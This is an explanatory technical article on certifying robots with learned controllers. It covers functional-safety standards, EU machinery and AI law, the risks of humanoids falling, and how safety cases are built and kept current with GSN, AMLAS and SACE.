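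Boston Dynamics added a learned policy to the walking software of its four-legged robot Spot in 2024 but kept a classical controller underneath. The policy chooses settings for the classical controller, which still calculates how the legs should move. The company tests new versions in simulation and on its own robots before customers receive them. Spot's emergency stop has a mode in which the robot sits down before the motors lose power. Sitting down is better than collapsing, but it requires working legs and fairly level ground.

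Keeping the classical controller limits the commands the policy can send, but it does not prevent falls. Either part can use a wrong estimate of how slippery a step is, but falls are frequent enough to measure. To claim with 95% confidence that a new version falls less than once in 50 km, a developer needs about 150 km of walking without a fall. Ten robots walking at 1 m/s can cover that distance in a little over four hours. The claim holds only if the test routes contain stairs, gravel and wet floors in realistic proportions.

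Such a rate would still be far from a safety target. Suppose a robot walks 2 km a day, falls once in 50 km, and hits someone in one fall out of 100. It would injure a person about once in 60,000 hours, which is roughly 17 times the highest dangerous-failure rate in PL d. It would be very hard to demonstrate that an improved walking policy had closed that gap. Keeping people off the stairs while the robot is on them is cheaper and much easier to check.

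### The robot excavator

In the 2000s, engineers at Lancaster University studied how an excavator could drive itself safely around a building site. Their machine, LUCIE, was a small tracked excavator with a laser scanner, a tilt sensor and satellite positioning accurate to about 25 mm. It had already dug trenches by itself in several soil types. Driving was harder to justify as safe because a building site changes every day and people walk across it.

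The team identified three main hazards, which were hitting something on the surface, hitting something buried while digging, and toppling over, and built fault trees for them. Most of the basic events in LUCIE's trees were features of the site that the robot might not perceive correctly, rather than the component failures that make up most of an ordinary fault tree. For example, loose ground could make the robot leave its planned path, and driving over bumps could disturb the laser readings. More reliable components would do little about such causes.

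The team therefore proposed that the excavator should estimate its own risk before each action. The controller keeps a probability for each state it might be in, such as "on rough ground" or "near a trench", and predicts how each possible action would change those probabilities. A fault tree converts them into the probability of each accident, which the controller multiplies by a penalty for severity. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

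V = W × S + (1 − W) × T,

where S is the safety score, T is the score for progress towards the target, and W, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to safety.

Suppose driving straight ahead has a progress score of 3 and a 2% chance of toppling, and toppling has a penalty of 100, so S = −2. A detour has a progress score of 1 and no risk of toppling. With W = 0.75, driving straight scores −0.75 and the detour scores 0.25, so the excavator takes the detour. With W = 0.25, driving straight scores 1.75 and the detour scores 0.75, so the excavator drives straight despite the risk.

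In simulator tests of the method, a trench lay across the excavator's route, and the excavator made a new decision every 2.5 s. It turned away earlier when the trench's position was less certain. When the slope of the ground was very uncertain and the weight on safety was high, the excavator stopped after almost every movement to scan the ground again. With W = 0.1, it drove into the trench and toppled.

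Stopping to look again is a sensible response to uncertainty, and few of the controllers described so far do it. The weighted sum is much harder to defend in a safety case, because a large enough reward for progress can outweigh any finite penalty. A 2% chance of toppling every 2.5 s would be unacceptable on any site. Perseverance's planner avoids this problem by comparing travel times only among paths that pass the clearance check. LUCIE could have done the same by first removing every action whose risk of toppling exceeded a fixed limit.

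The excavator also looked only two decisions, or 5 s, ahead, so it could steer towards the trench before the danger affected its choice. The driving tests were simulations, so nobody established how often a real machine would topple under this controller. Engineers had checked the logic of RAVON's speed control with a model checker, but LUCIE's safety depended on probabilities that somebody had to estimate for each site.

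Stopping is safer for an excavator than for a walking robot, but it is not always safe. LUCIE's hydraulic valves block the flow of oil when they close, so the arm stays up if the controller stops. But if the excavator stops on the crumbling edge of a trench, it can still topple, and a raised arm makes this more likely. So the fallback has to act before the excavator reaches the edge.

### Nuclear sites, farms and quarries

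At Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, operators use Spot to inspect areas where radiation makes it dangerous for people to work. The robot improves safety mainly by keeping people out of these areas, but if it falls in a contaminated room, it may block a route or need someone to retrieve it.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees the site, requires the site licence holder to justify the work in a safety case and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator does not approve robots by model. In 2024 it published joint principles on AI with its counterparts in Canada and the United States, which focus on how much autonomy a system has and how serious its failure would be. A camera robot under an operator's supervision is therefore much easier to justify than the same robot opening valves by itself, even with the same walking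 policy.

ISO 18497, the international standard for autonomous farm machines, has had four parts since 2024, covering general design, protection against obstacles, zones for autonomous operation, and verification and validation. ISO 17757 covers autonomous machines in earth-moving and mining. Both standards treat the area around the machine, including who may enter it, as part of the safety arrangement. Controlling access is practical in a mine, where driverless trucks can run on roads that nobody else uses, but a building site usually cannot be cleared of people.

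A tractor in a tall crop shows why the zone matters. A tractor that drives at 5 m/s, takes 0.5 s to begin braking and slows at 2 m/s² needs 8.75 m and 3 s to stop. A person walking towards it covers another 4.8 m in that time, so its sensors must detect people at 13.6 m. If the crop hides anyone more than 5 m away, the tractor has to slow to about 2.25 m/s. The farmer can accept the lower speed or keep people out of the field. If the safety case relies on keeping people out, it must also set out how the farmer will know that nobody, including a child lying between the rows, is in the field when the tractor starts.

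## Certifying industrial robots and humanoids

While a mission team or a nuclear regulator judges one robot in one place, a company that sells robots has to satisfy many customers and authorities. It therefore usually designs to published standards and pays an independent body to confirm that the product meets them. The certificate covers specific functions of the product, which seldom include the learned policy.

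### Which documents apply and who assesses

The main standard for a robot arm is ISO 10218. Part 1 applies to the arm as the manufacturer sells it. Part 2 applies to the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the layout of the cell. The company that installs the robot has to meet Part 2. Both parts rely on ISO 13849 for the reliability of the safety functions. A certification body may check the manufacturer's work, the installer's or both.

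It is less clear which standard applies to the inspection robot, because ISO 10218 does not cover driving. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, but a robot that carries only a camera may not count as a truck. ISO is drafting a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that are not trucks and do not need active control to balance. Until that standard appears, the developer can apply ISO 13849 to the brake, borrow suitable requirements from ISO 3691-4 and justify the choice to the assessor.

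### How an assessor arrives at PL d

Under ISO 13849, the developer calculates a safety function's failure rate from how often the hardware parts fail dangerously, how they are arranged, what share of their faults the system detects, and how likely one cause is to disable two parts at once. Developers don't establish the rate by testing, which would take three million hours for a PL d claim.

Suppose a single chain from scanner to brake fails dangerously once in 30 years of continuous running, or 3.8 times in a million hours, which meets only PL b. The developer adds a second chain that can also stop the robot, and self-tests that detect 90% of failures immediately. The other 10% stay hidden, for up to 20 years if the robot is in service that long. A rough calculation gives 0.25 cases per million hours in which one chain fails while the other has a hidden fault. If 2% of failures disable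 both chains together, they add 0.08. The total of about 0.33 per million hours is within PL d.

This works because manufacturers have failure data for valves, relays and sensors. A neural network has no comparable data, because it does not wear out and it gives the same wrong output whenever it receives the same input. Engineers call such faults systematic. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), developers following IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calculate a failure probability for random faults and use additional methods to avoid systematic ones where the danger is high. For ordinary software, those methods include tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, which nobody can do with a network's weights.

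### Certified limits around the policy

Developers usually avoid this problem by giving the policy no safety function, as on the inspection robot. For an arm, the separate safety controller monitors force as well as speed and distance from people, and stops the arm if any of them passes its limit.

A simple collision model shows where a speed limit comes from. If the person's body behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the force peaks at F = v√(μk), where v is the speed of the impact and 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H combines the moving masses of the robot and the person. Suppose the arm's moving mass is 10 kg, the person's torso is 40 kg, k is 25,000 N/m and the highest acceptable force is 280 N. Then μ is 8 kg and the arm may move at no more than

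280/√(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s

when someone could be within reach. The developer can retrain the policy every week without repeating this calculation.

The calculation has to change if the gripper picks up a screwdriver, because 280 N on a sharp point would pierce the skin. A certificate for the arm cannot cover every tool, so the installer must assess the finished application under Part 2.

### One certificate from 2026

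Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) is a press release about an arm that reaches 900 mm, carries 5 kg and moves at up to 10 m/s. The company describes it as the first high-speed industrial arm to receive safety certification for use without a fence. Built-in range sensors detect moving objects, and the arm adjusts its speed in response. Mantis says that SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and that all 47 of its safety functions reach PL d.

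| Claim in the announcement | What a certificate to these two standards can support |
|---|---|
| 47 safety functions at PL d | The reliability of the functions listed on the certificate, under its stated conditions |
| High-speed work near people without fences | Part of the case, since each installation needs its own assessment |
| An end to the compromise between safety and speed | Nothing, because this is a commercial claim |
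| "Physical AI" | Nothing about how well the AI performs its task |
| A platform for safe humanoids | Nothing, because the product is an arm |

The arm still has to trade speed for safety. A 5 kg load moving at 10 m/s has 250 joules of kinetic energy, a hundred times as much as at 1 m/s, so the arm must slow down when somebody comes close. Good sensing lets it run fast for more of the day, which is useful but a smaller improvement than the publicity suggests. The number of safety functions is also a poor guide, because the one that matters for a given hazard might be missing. Mantis's announcement does not give the arm's stopping time or the edition of ISO 10218-1. A buyer should ask for the certificate itself, with its list of functions, response times and conditions of use.

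Other documents cover much less than their headlines suggest. In February 2026, SGS issued a "Verification of Conformity" for DOBOT's CR 30H arms, under a headline about "ISO 10218 cybersecurity certification". SGS had assessed the arms against the cybersecurity requirements of the standard's 2025 edition, such as access control and secure software updates. These requirements matter because an intruder who can change a speed limit can injure someone. But the document does not show how quickly the arm stops, and a buyer who noticed only the standard's number might assume that it did.

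### When the learned component is the safety function

The inspection robot currently slows down for every moving object. Its developer might prefer to use a network to detect people, so that the robot slows only for them. But if the network misclassified a person as a trolley, the brake would act too late. The network would therefore be part of the safety function and would have to meet PL d.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above, and level 2 has the same failure rates as PL d. This recommendation is narrower than a ban on learned safety functions, but the standard gives developers no accepted way to justify such functions.

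ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. The certification company Nemko points out that it is a technical report, which contains guidance rather than requirements. An assessor can use it to decide what to ask but cannot certify that a product conforms to it.

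The developer first classifies how the system uses AI, on a scale from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where it is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places a program that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators at level D, because an independent shutdown system with conventional logic acts regardless of what the AI predicts. The developer then considers the type of AI technology and how far existing functional safety standards can apply to it.

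The inspection robot's policy can also qualify for level D, but only while it has no influence over the brake. Some mobile robots switch to a smaller detection zone in narrow aisles so that the shelves do not trigger a stop. If the policy chose the zone, it could shrink the zone in an open area and let the robot get too close to someone before braking. Choosing the zone would therefore be enough to disqualify the policy from level D, even if it never commanded the brake directly.

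ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469 that adds requirements, is still in draft. Part 1 contains the requirements, and *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a document for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a developer who wants certification for a learned safety function has to agree the evidence with an assessor case by case, and for most products the separate brake is cheaper.

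### European law from January 2027

Standards are voluntary, but a company that sells machinery in the European Union must comply with the law. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Suppliers may continue to sell products that reached the market lawfully before that date, and existing type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire.

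The manufacturer must assess the risks and meet the essential requirements in Annex III. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must also assess products in the six categories listed in Part A of Annex I. Two of these categories involve machine learning: safety components with wholly or partly "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. For that machinery, the outside assessment is required only for the learned safety system.

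The inspection robot's policy ensures no safety function, so neither category applies to it. A network that decided when to brake for people might need outside assessment, depending on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is not in the regulation's list of definitions. In ordinary English the term suggests a system that keeps learning after delivery, which would exclude a network with fixed weights. But the regulation lets the Commission put a product in Part A when methods for assessing its risks are uncertain, and that reason also applies to a fixed network. A developer would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading without first asking an assessment body.

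Some requirements in Annex III affect the design of any robot with a learned controller.

| Requirement | One way for the inspection robot to meet it |
|---|---|
| Self-evolving machinery must stay within its defined task and movement space | The safety controller enforces a boundary that the policy cannot change |
| Self-evolving machinery must record safety-related decisions by its software, and the data must be kept for a year | The robot logs scanner readings and brake commands |
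| The machine must be able to keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload | The developer gives every release a permanent identifier |
| Settings must not change in hazardous ways, even while the machine is learning | The safety limits are in memory that the training software cannot write to |

The AI Act will affect machinery mostly through the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so most of the Act's rules for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Meanwhile, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show conformity. EUROGIP, a French body concerned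 with occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The amendment leaves a gap of up to 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the added AI requirements, but manufacturers still have to assess the risks from AI. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises them to base the assessment on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology, partly to limit their liability.

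Calling a policy "not a safety function" may not settle its legal status either. The amended AI Act defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second criterion could cover a policy that steers a heavy robot, although the developer could argue that the brake prevents a policy failure from endangering anyone. A system that is a safety component is not automatically high-risk, since the Act sets further conditions.

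### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, which requires conformity assessment before a company sells an industrial robot. US employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and much of the pressure to follow standards comes from customers. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, the American automation trade association, told ZDNet Korea that standards are not law but that companies have to follow them once a customer or regulator demands certification.

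Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has drafted a plan to produce standards specifically for humanoids by 2028, covering testing, safety governance and capability grading. Public comment on the draft closed in September 2026.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

The inspection robot can rely on a brake because it is safe once it stands still. A humanoid, like the four-legged robot on the stairs, may fall and injure someone if an emergency stop cuts power to its motors.

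If a humanoid 1.7 m tall loses power while leaning by 5° and falls like a rigid pole, it reaches the floor after about 1.2 s, with its head moving at 7 m/s. Anyone within 1.7 m may be hit. A person walking towards it covers another 2 m during the fall, so the safe distance is about 3.7 m, even though the robot was standing still. A real humanoid's knees and hips would probably fold, which would shorten its reach but make the direction of the fall harder to predict.

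The Machinery Regulation accounts for the harm that stopping a machine can cause. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and must trigger protective movements where necessary. The regulation exempts machines from this requirement if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also requires that an interruption of the power supply not lead to a hazardous situation, which is difficult to ensure for a humanoid with a single battery.

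A humanoid could kneel or sit before its motors lose power, as Spot can. But it has to keep its balance on the way down, and in many humanoids a learned policy does the balancing. The policy would then be part of the safety function and would need evidence at the required performance level, which the usual route was designed to avoid. A developer could write a simple crouching controller by hand and verify it separately, but that controller would have to work from any posture the policy might leave the robot in, including mid-stride with a box in its hands. Another option is to accept that the robot may fall and to keep people out of range.

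### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is the first draft standard aimed at this problem. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Franklin explained that the committee grouped them by this property because the industry could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid.

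The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover homes or shops. It also leaves out robots that an operator drives by remote control, the hazards of underground or nuclear sites, and the hazards of carrying molten metal or acids. Part 1 deals with the robot, and a later Part 2 will deal with its installation. A buyer whose robot conforms to Part 1 will therefore still have to show that the workplace is safe.

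More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, and Franklin gave a target of about May 2028. ISO lists it at the committee draft stage. DIN has a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard. Even if that target is met, manufacturers will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation for at least 15 months without a dedicated standard for humanoids. According to a buyers' guide summarised in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), none of the five ISO documents it examined on humanoids and legged robots had been published. The guide advises companies to define where the robot will work, what it will do and who will be around it before talking to a supplier, because the same humanoid can come under different standards on a production line and in a service job.

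### What makers do in the meantime

Fences avoid most of these difficulties. If a gate interlock stops the humanoid before anyone can reach it, a fall damages only equipment. But fences take up floor space and prevent the robot from working beside people, which is one of the main reasons for buying a humanoid.

Some companies are trying to replace the fence with sensors. Business Report, citing Bloomberg, says Nvidia is developing safety systems for humanoids that combine computers on the robot, external sensors and layers of software, so that one system can override another's faulty decision. A major part of this work is Halos, a framework meant to standardise how developers test, validate and monitor robots. External sensors suit a humanoid because they stay still, can see behind the robot and keep working when it falls. They could form an independent safety function, provided they share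 no software or training data with the policy they check. But they can only signal when the robot should stop, and the robot still needs a safe way to do so.

### Makers and assessors

Manufacturers complain that safety requirements make robots too slow or keep them behind fences. The simulation by Parma and colleagues gives this complaint some support, since an arm that obeyed the conventional separation rule ran at 15% of its planned pace. Mantis presents safety, rather than intelligence, as the bottleneck for robots with AI. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has asked American policymakers to favour voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation. Agility would benefit commercially from this approach, but early binding rules can also lock in the wrong design. For example, a law that required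 every robot to cut motor power in an emergency would make humanoids more dangerous.

An assessor can reply that the standards do not prohibit fast robots or learned policies but do require evidence about the functions that protect people. For humanoids, there is little such evidence. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, fewer examined standards, and research was slow to take up key safety standards. Demonstrations cannot supply the missing evidence. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports an argument by Erikk Cass of iMerit that a polished demonstration shows what a robot does in ideal conditions, not in rare, confusing ones. Cass's argument is correct, although iMerit has an interest in it because the company sells data services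 to AI developers.

The assessors have the better argument for robots that work near people today. Accident reports alone will not settle the matter, because working out how often accidents happen also requires the number of operating hours. Under the Machinery Regulation, the Commission must consider known accidents and serious near misses when it decides whether to add a product to the list that requires outside assessment, which does not currently include humanoids as a category.

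Humanoids should soon accumulate many operating hours, but those hours will be divided among many models. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, while Xinhua reports more than 400 models developed in China alone. That averages about 200 robots per model at most. A fleet of 200 would have to run continuously for 20 months to reach the three million hours required for PL d, whereas a fleet of 10,000 would need only 300 hours from each robot. The hours would count only if the robots had worked near people and run the same software, and if somebody had recorded every failure.

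## Building the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

By this stage, the developer of the inspection robot has a hazard list, a proof about the monitor, a record of brake tests and a calculation of hardware failures. None of these shows by itself that the robot is safe. The proof relies on an assumed braking distance, and the brake tests don't check whether the scanner detects people. The safety case joins these pieces into one argument, so that an assessor can see what each piece supports and which claims still lack evidence.

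### Drawing the argument

Developers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report. A context element states the conditions under which a goal applies. An assumption is a statement the developer accepts without giving evidence. The table shows a short case for the inspection robot, which has a learned driving policy and two separate chains from scanner to brake.

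| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The robot fails to brake in time for a person at most once in a million hours, over two years of service |
| Context C1 | Dry, level floor, adult staff who walk, speeds up to 2 m/s |
| Strategy S1 | Show that the robot can always still stop, whatever the policy requests, and that the brake works when needed |
| Goal G2 | The monitor passes a command only if the robot could still stop in time afterwards |
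| Solution for G2 | Proof of the monitor's rule |
| Goal G3 | The brake stops the robot from 2 m/s within 1.6 m |
| Solution for G3 | 300 test stops on the factory floor, the longest 1.56 m |
| Goal G4 | Hardware faults disable both chains less than once in a million hours |
| Solution for G4 | Failure calculation, giving 0.33 per million hours |
| Assumption A1 | At least one scanner detects every person, with an error of at most 0.1 m |

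The test stops cannot support the failure rate in G1. After 300 stops without an overrun, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of stops overrun. If the robot brakes for people four times an hour, a 1% rate would still mean an overrun every 25 hours on average. The stops show how far the robot travels when the brake works, and the hardware calculation estimates how often the brake fails. The developer also needs physical evidence that stopping distance varies little, such as measurements of brake force and tyre grip.

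A1 is the weakest part of the safety case. With the miss rates assumed earlier, shared causes such as very dark clothing make both scanners miss the same person about once in a million encounters, or four times in a million hours. That is four times the limit in G1, before counting any hardware faults.

In GSN, the developer can leave A1 as an assumption and the diagram will still look complete. An assessor should ask the developer to make A1 a goal with its own evidence. The goal fails with these figures, so the developer would have to change the robot, for example by replacing one laser scanner with a sensor that dark clothing does not affect.

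### AMLAS for learned components

The worked case makes no claim about the network. A developer who needs such a claim, perhaps because a network decides which objects are people, can follow AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces a section of the GSN argument. The method is designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for policies that learn by trial and error.

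| Stage | What AMLAS produces | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | None |
| Safety requirements | Requirements that engineers can test on a network | They often match those of the whole system |
| Data management | Development, internal test and verification data | Plans for training, internal testing and verification |
| Learning | The network, a development log and internal test results | The log includes the reward function |
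| Verification | Results on the verification data | Tests follow the verification plan |
| Deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous outputs | The log covers sequences of states |

The second stage turns a requirement about the world into one about the network's output. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 m away, so the box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit.

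In the third stage, the developer checks whether the data cover the operating envelope. For a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations to consider. The verification team looks for realistic ways to make the network fail and hides its data from the developers, who could otherwise train the network to pass those cases. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* quotes a company that used the method on a simulated satellite mission to monitor wildfires.

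Reinforcement learning has no fixed data set, because the policy's own actions affect what it observes next. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the three data sets with three plans. They tried this on a simulated vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, the vehicle reached its goal in 60.2%, averaged about 16 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.6%. The verification team then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It reached its goal in only 57.6% and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans.

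The targeted trials justified a separate verification plan, but the random trials were weaker evidence than they seemed. The 95% interval around 60.2% runs from 57% to 63%, so these trials did not establish a success rate of 60%. An average of 16 steps does not show that every mission took fewer than 20. Imrie and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a physical robot.

### SACE for the whole robot

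AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, and a companion method, SACE, covers where they come from. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top claim into two parts: the system is safe inside its operating context, and it remains safe if it leaves that context.

| SACE stage | What it produces |
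|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A model of the operating domain, and scenarios within it |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Situations in which a decision by the system could cause harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept | A specification of how the system must behave to stay safe |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each level of the design |
| 5. Design assurance | A justified design at each level |
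| 6. Hazardous failures | Failures that the design could introduce, with remedies |
| 7. Out-of-context operation | A way to recognise the boundary, and a strategy for minimising risk beyond it |
| 8. Verification | A strategy, a plan and results |

The first stage should reveal the inspection robot's problem with the glass door. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example of an office robot whose domain model lists "walls" and "doors" but not what they are made of, although a laser may fail to detect translucent ones.

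At the seventh stage, the developer has to show that the robot recognises when it is approaching, crossing or re-entering the boundary of its domain, and does so neither too early nor too late. The inspection robot in the worked case cannot do this for a wet floor, so the case needs one of the remedies given earlier, such as basing the margin on wet-floor braking.

### Different proofs for different software

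Even with a good structure, results from different verification tools may not fit together. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, which covers a simulated Mars rover that chose its own route between waypoints. They used one model checker for the decision-making program, another (FDR4) for the messages that operate the wheels, arm and mast, and the program verifier Dafny for the link between the decision-maker and its surroundings. For example, they proved that the rover takes no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready.

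Cardoso and colleagues used the formal models to write runtime monitors, which checked whether the assumptions behind some of these results held while the system ran in simulation. For example, the Dafny model counts conditions at a waypoint as "Fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5, and one monitor checked the simulation's messages against this rule. The team left a framework for combining all the results to future work.

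A safety case would show why that framework matters. The first model checker proved that after the rover sets off for waypoint A, it eventually believes it is at A. If its wheels slip and its position estimate is wrong, it can believe this while it is somewhere else. The argument therefore needs another goal, that the estimate is accurate enough, supported by evidence from navigation tests.

### Keeping the argument up to date

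A safety case can become outdated as soon as somebody changes the robot. *ACCESS* (2024) describes how to organise the whole development process around an evolving assurance case, using an underwater vehicle as an example. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of the updating. Their example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store, slows down at a warning level and halts at a critical one. When an engineer saves the file of properties, their software reruns PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and rebuilds the GSN argument from the results.

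The plan also covers robots in service. Monitors would reopen a goal when its assumptions fail, and the developer would classify each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain after a change. So far, the team has built only the design-time part, and engineers still have to link FDR4 results by hand.

Automation keeps the argument consistent with the properties, but it does not check whether the properties express what was intended. One property is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. Its formula, P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)], requires only that warning-level radiation and the slower mode occur together at some point. A robot that switched to the slower mode at the first warning but not at the second would satisfy it. The software would then put this result into every new version of the argument.

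Updating is harder for robots that use foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those used for language and images), because suppliers may replace them often. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract for each component that states what it assumes about its inputs and what its outputs must satisfy. If a new model meets the same contract and its outputs keep the same meaning, the developer may need to reassess only that component. If the meaning of the outputs changes, several later claims may fail. The paper is a research agenda, so the approach still needs testing on complete robots.

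### What survives a change

After a change, the developer should classify each GSN element as valid, invalid or uncertain. An uncertain element should count as invalid until somebody finds evidence for it. The developer then repeats the affected work and asks an independent reviewer to check the revised argument before releasing the new version. The table applies this process to three changes to the inspection robot.

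| Evidence | Retrained policy | New gripper | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Survives if the task is the same | Repeat | Repeat |
| Monitor's proof | Survives if the policy has no other route to the motors | Logic survives, distances need recalculating | Logic survives, distances need checking |
| Brake tests | Survive | Repeat with the heaviest load | Repeat on the new floor |
| Hardware calculation | Survives unless the robot brakes more often | Check the load on the brake | Check temperature, dust and hours of use |
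| Evidence about the scanners | Check on the new policy's routes | Repeat if the gripper blocks the view | Repeat |
| Tests of the policy | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

A retrained policy can increase wear on the hardware even if the monitor stops every dangerous command. If the monitor brakes the robot 20 times an hour instead of four, the brake wears out about five times as fast. Before release, the developer can estimate the braking rate by running the new policy in the background while the old one drives, and counting how often the monitor would have intervened. The estimate is rough because the new policy's commands do not affect where the robot goes next.

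Adding a gripper increases a robot's braking distance. Suppose the gripper and its arm add 25 kg to a 100 kg robot and the braking force stays the same. The deceleration falls from 2 to 1.6 m/s², and the separation distance for an approaching person rises from 3.8 m to 4.4 m. If the gripper also extends 0.3 m in front of the robot, the distance becomes 4.7 m. The gripper also introduces hazards that the original hazard list does not cover, such as crushing a hand or dropping a part.

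At a new site, the same robot may meet people more often. With 12 encounters an hour instead of four, the rate at which both scanners miss someone triples. Going down a 5% ramp, the robot would brake at only about 1.5 m/s², which increases its stopping distance from 1.6 m to 1.9 m. With the gripper fitted as well, its stopping distance on the ramp is 2.4 m, more than adding the two separate increases would give. The developer therefore has to assess simultaneous changes together.

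### Field data that should stop the robot

AMLAS requires developers to monitor important assumptions during operation, but SACE does not cover managing safety in service. Developers therefore have to write specific rules for when to withdraw a robot. One event should be enough if it directly contradicts the safety argument, such as contact with a person, a stop from 2 m/s that takes more than 1.6 m, or a command that reaches the motors without passing through the monitor. Any other robots that could have the same fault should stop too.

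Other warnings depend on how often an event occurs. When only one scanner detects a person, the brake still works, but the other scanner has missed them. With the miss rate assumed earlier and four encounters an hour, this should happen about once in 1,250 hours, or four times in 5,000 hours across a fleet. If that rate is right, the probability of ten or more cases in 5,000 hours is below 1%, so ten is a reasonable point to stop the fleet and investigate. The count omits people both scanners miss, so the developer should sometimes compare the logs with recordings from fixed cameras. The robots should return to work only after the developer has revised the argument, because a week without further events would be weak evidence that the fault had gone.

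### Bias and confidence numbers

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports criticism that safety cases tend to suffer from confirmation bias and deal poorly with confidence and uncertainty. A developer who starts from the claim that the robot is safe and collects evidence for it has little reason to look for evidence against it, especially when a delivery date is approaching.

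Independent review can help if the reviewer sees the failed tests as well as the successful ones. A reviewer might catch an error like the one in the study by Imrie and colleagues, whose model uses state 2 for a collision and state 3 for reaching the goal. The printed formulas require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3, so a vehicle that usually crashed would pass. The reported results have the two outcomes the right way round, which suggests a slip in the text, but someone who expected the vehicle to pass could easily overlook it.

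Developers can also write doubts into the argument. SACE marks the points in a GSN diagram that need a separate argument for confidence, such as the claim that the hazard list is complete. For goal G3, one reason for doubt might be that the brake pads were new in all 300 tests. This doubt should stay in the safety case until somebody repeats the tests with worn pads.

Numerical confidence scores are harder to defend. In the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, a goal could reopen when its score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. If G1 depends on four supporting claims that each score 0.95, the chance that all four are true is 81% when the claims are independent, but could be anywhere from 80% to 95% when they are not. The scores may also be little more than opinions. Zheng and colleagues advise against combining proofs, test results and field data into a single score, because each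 depends on different assumptions.

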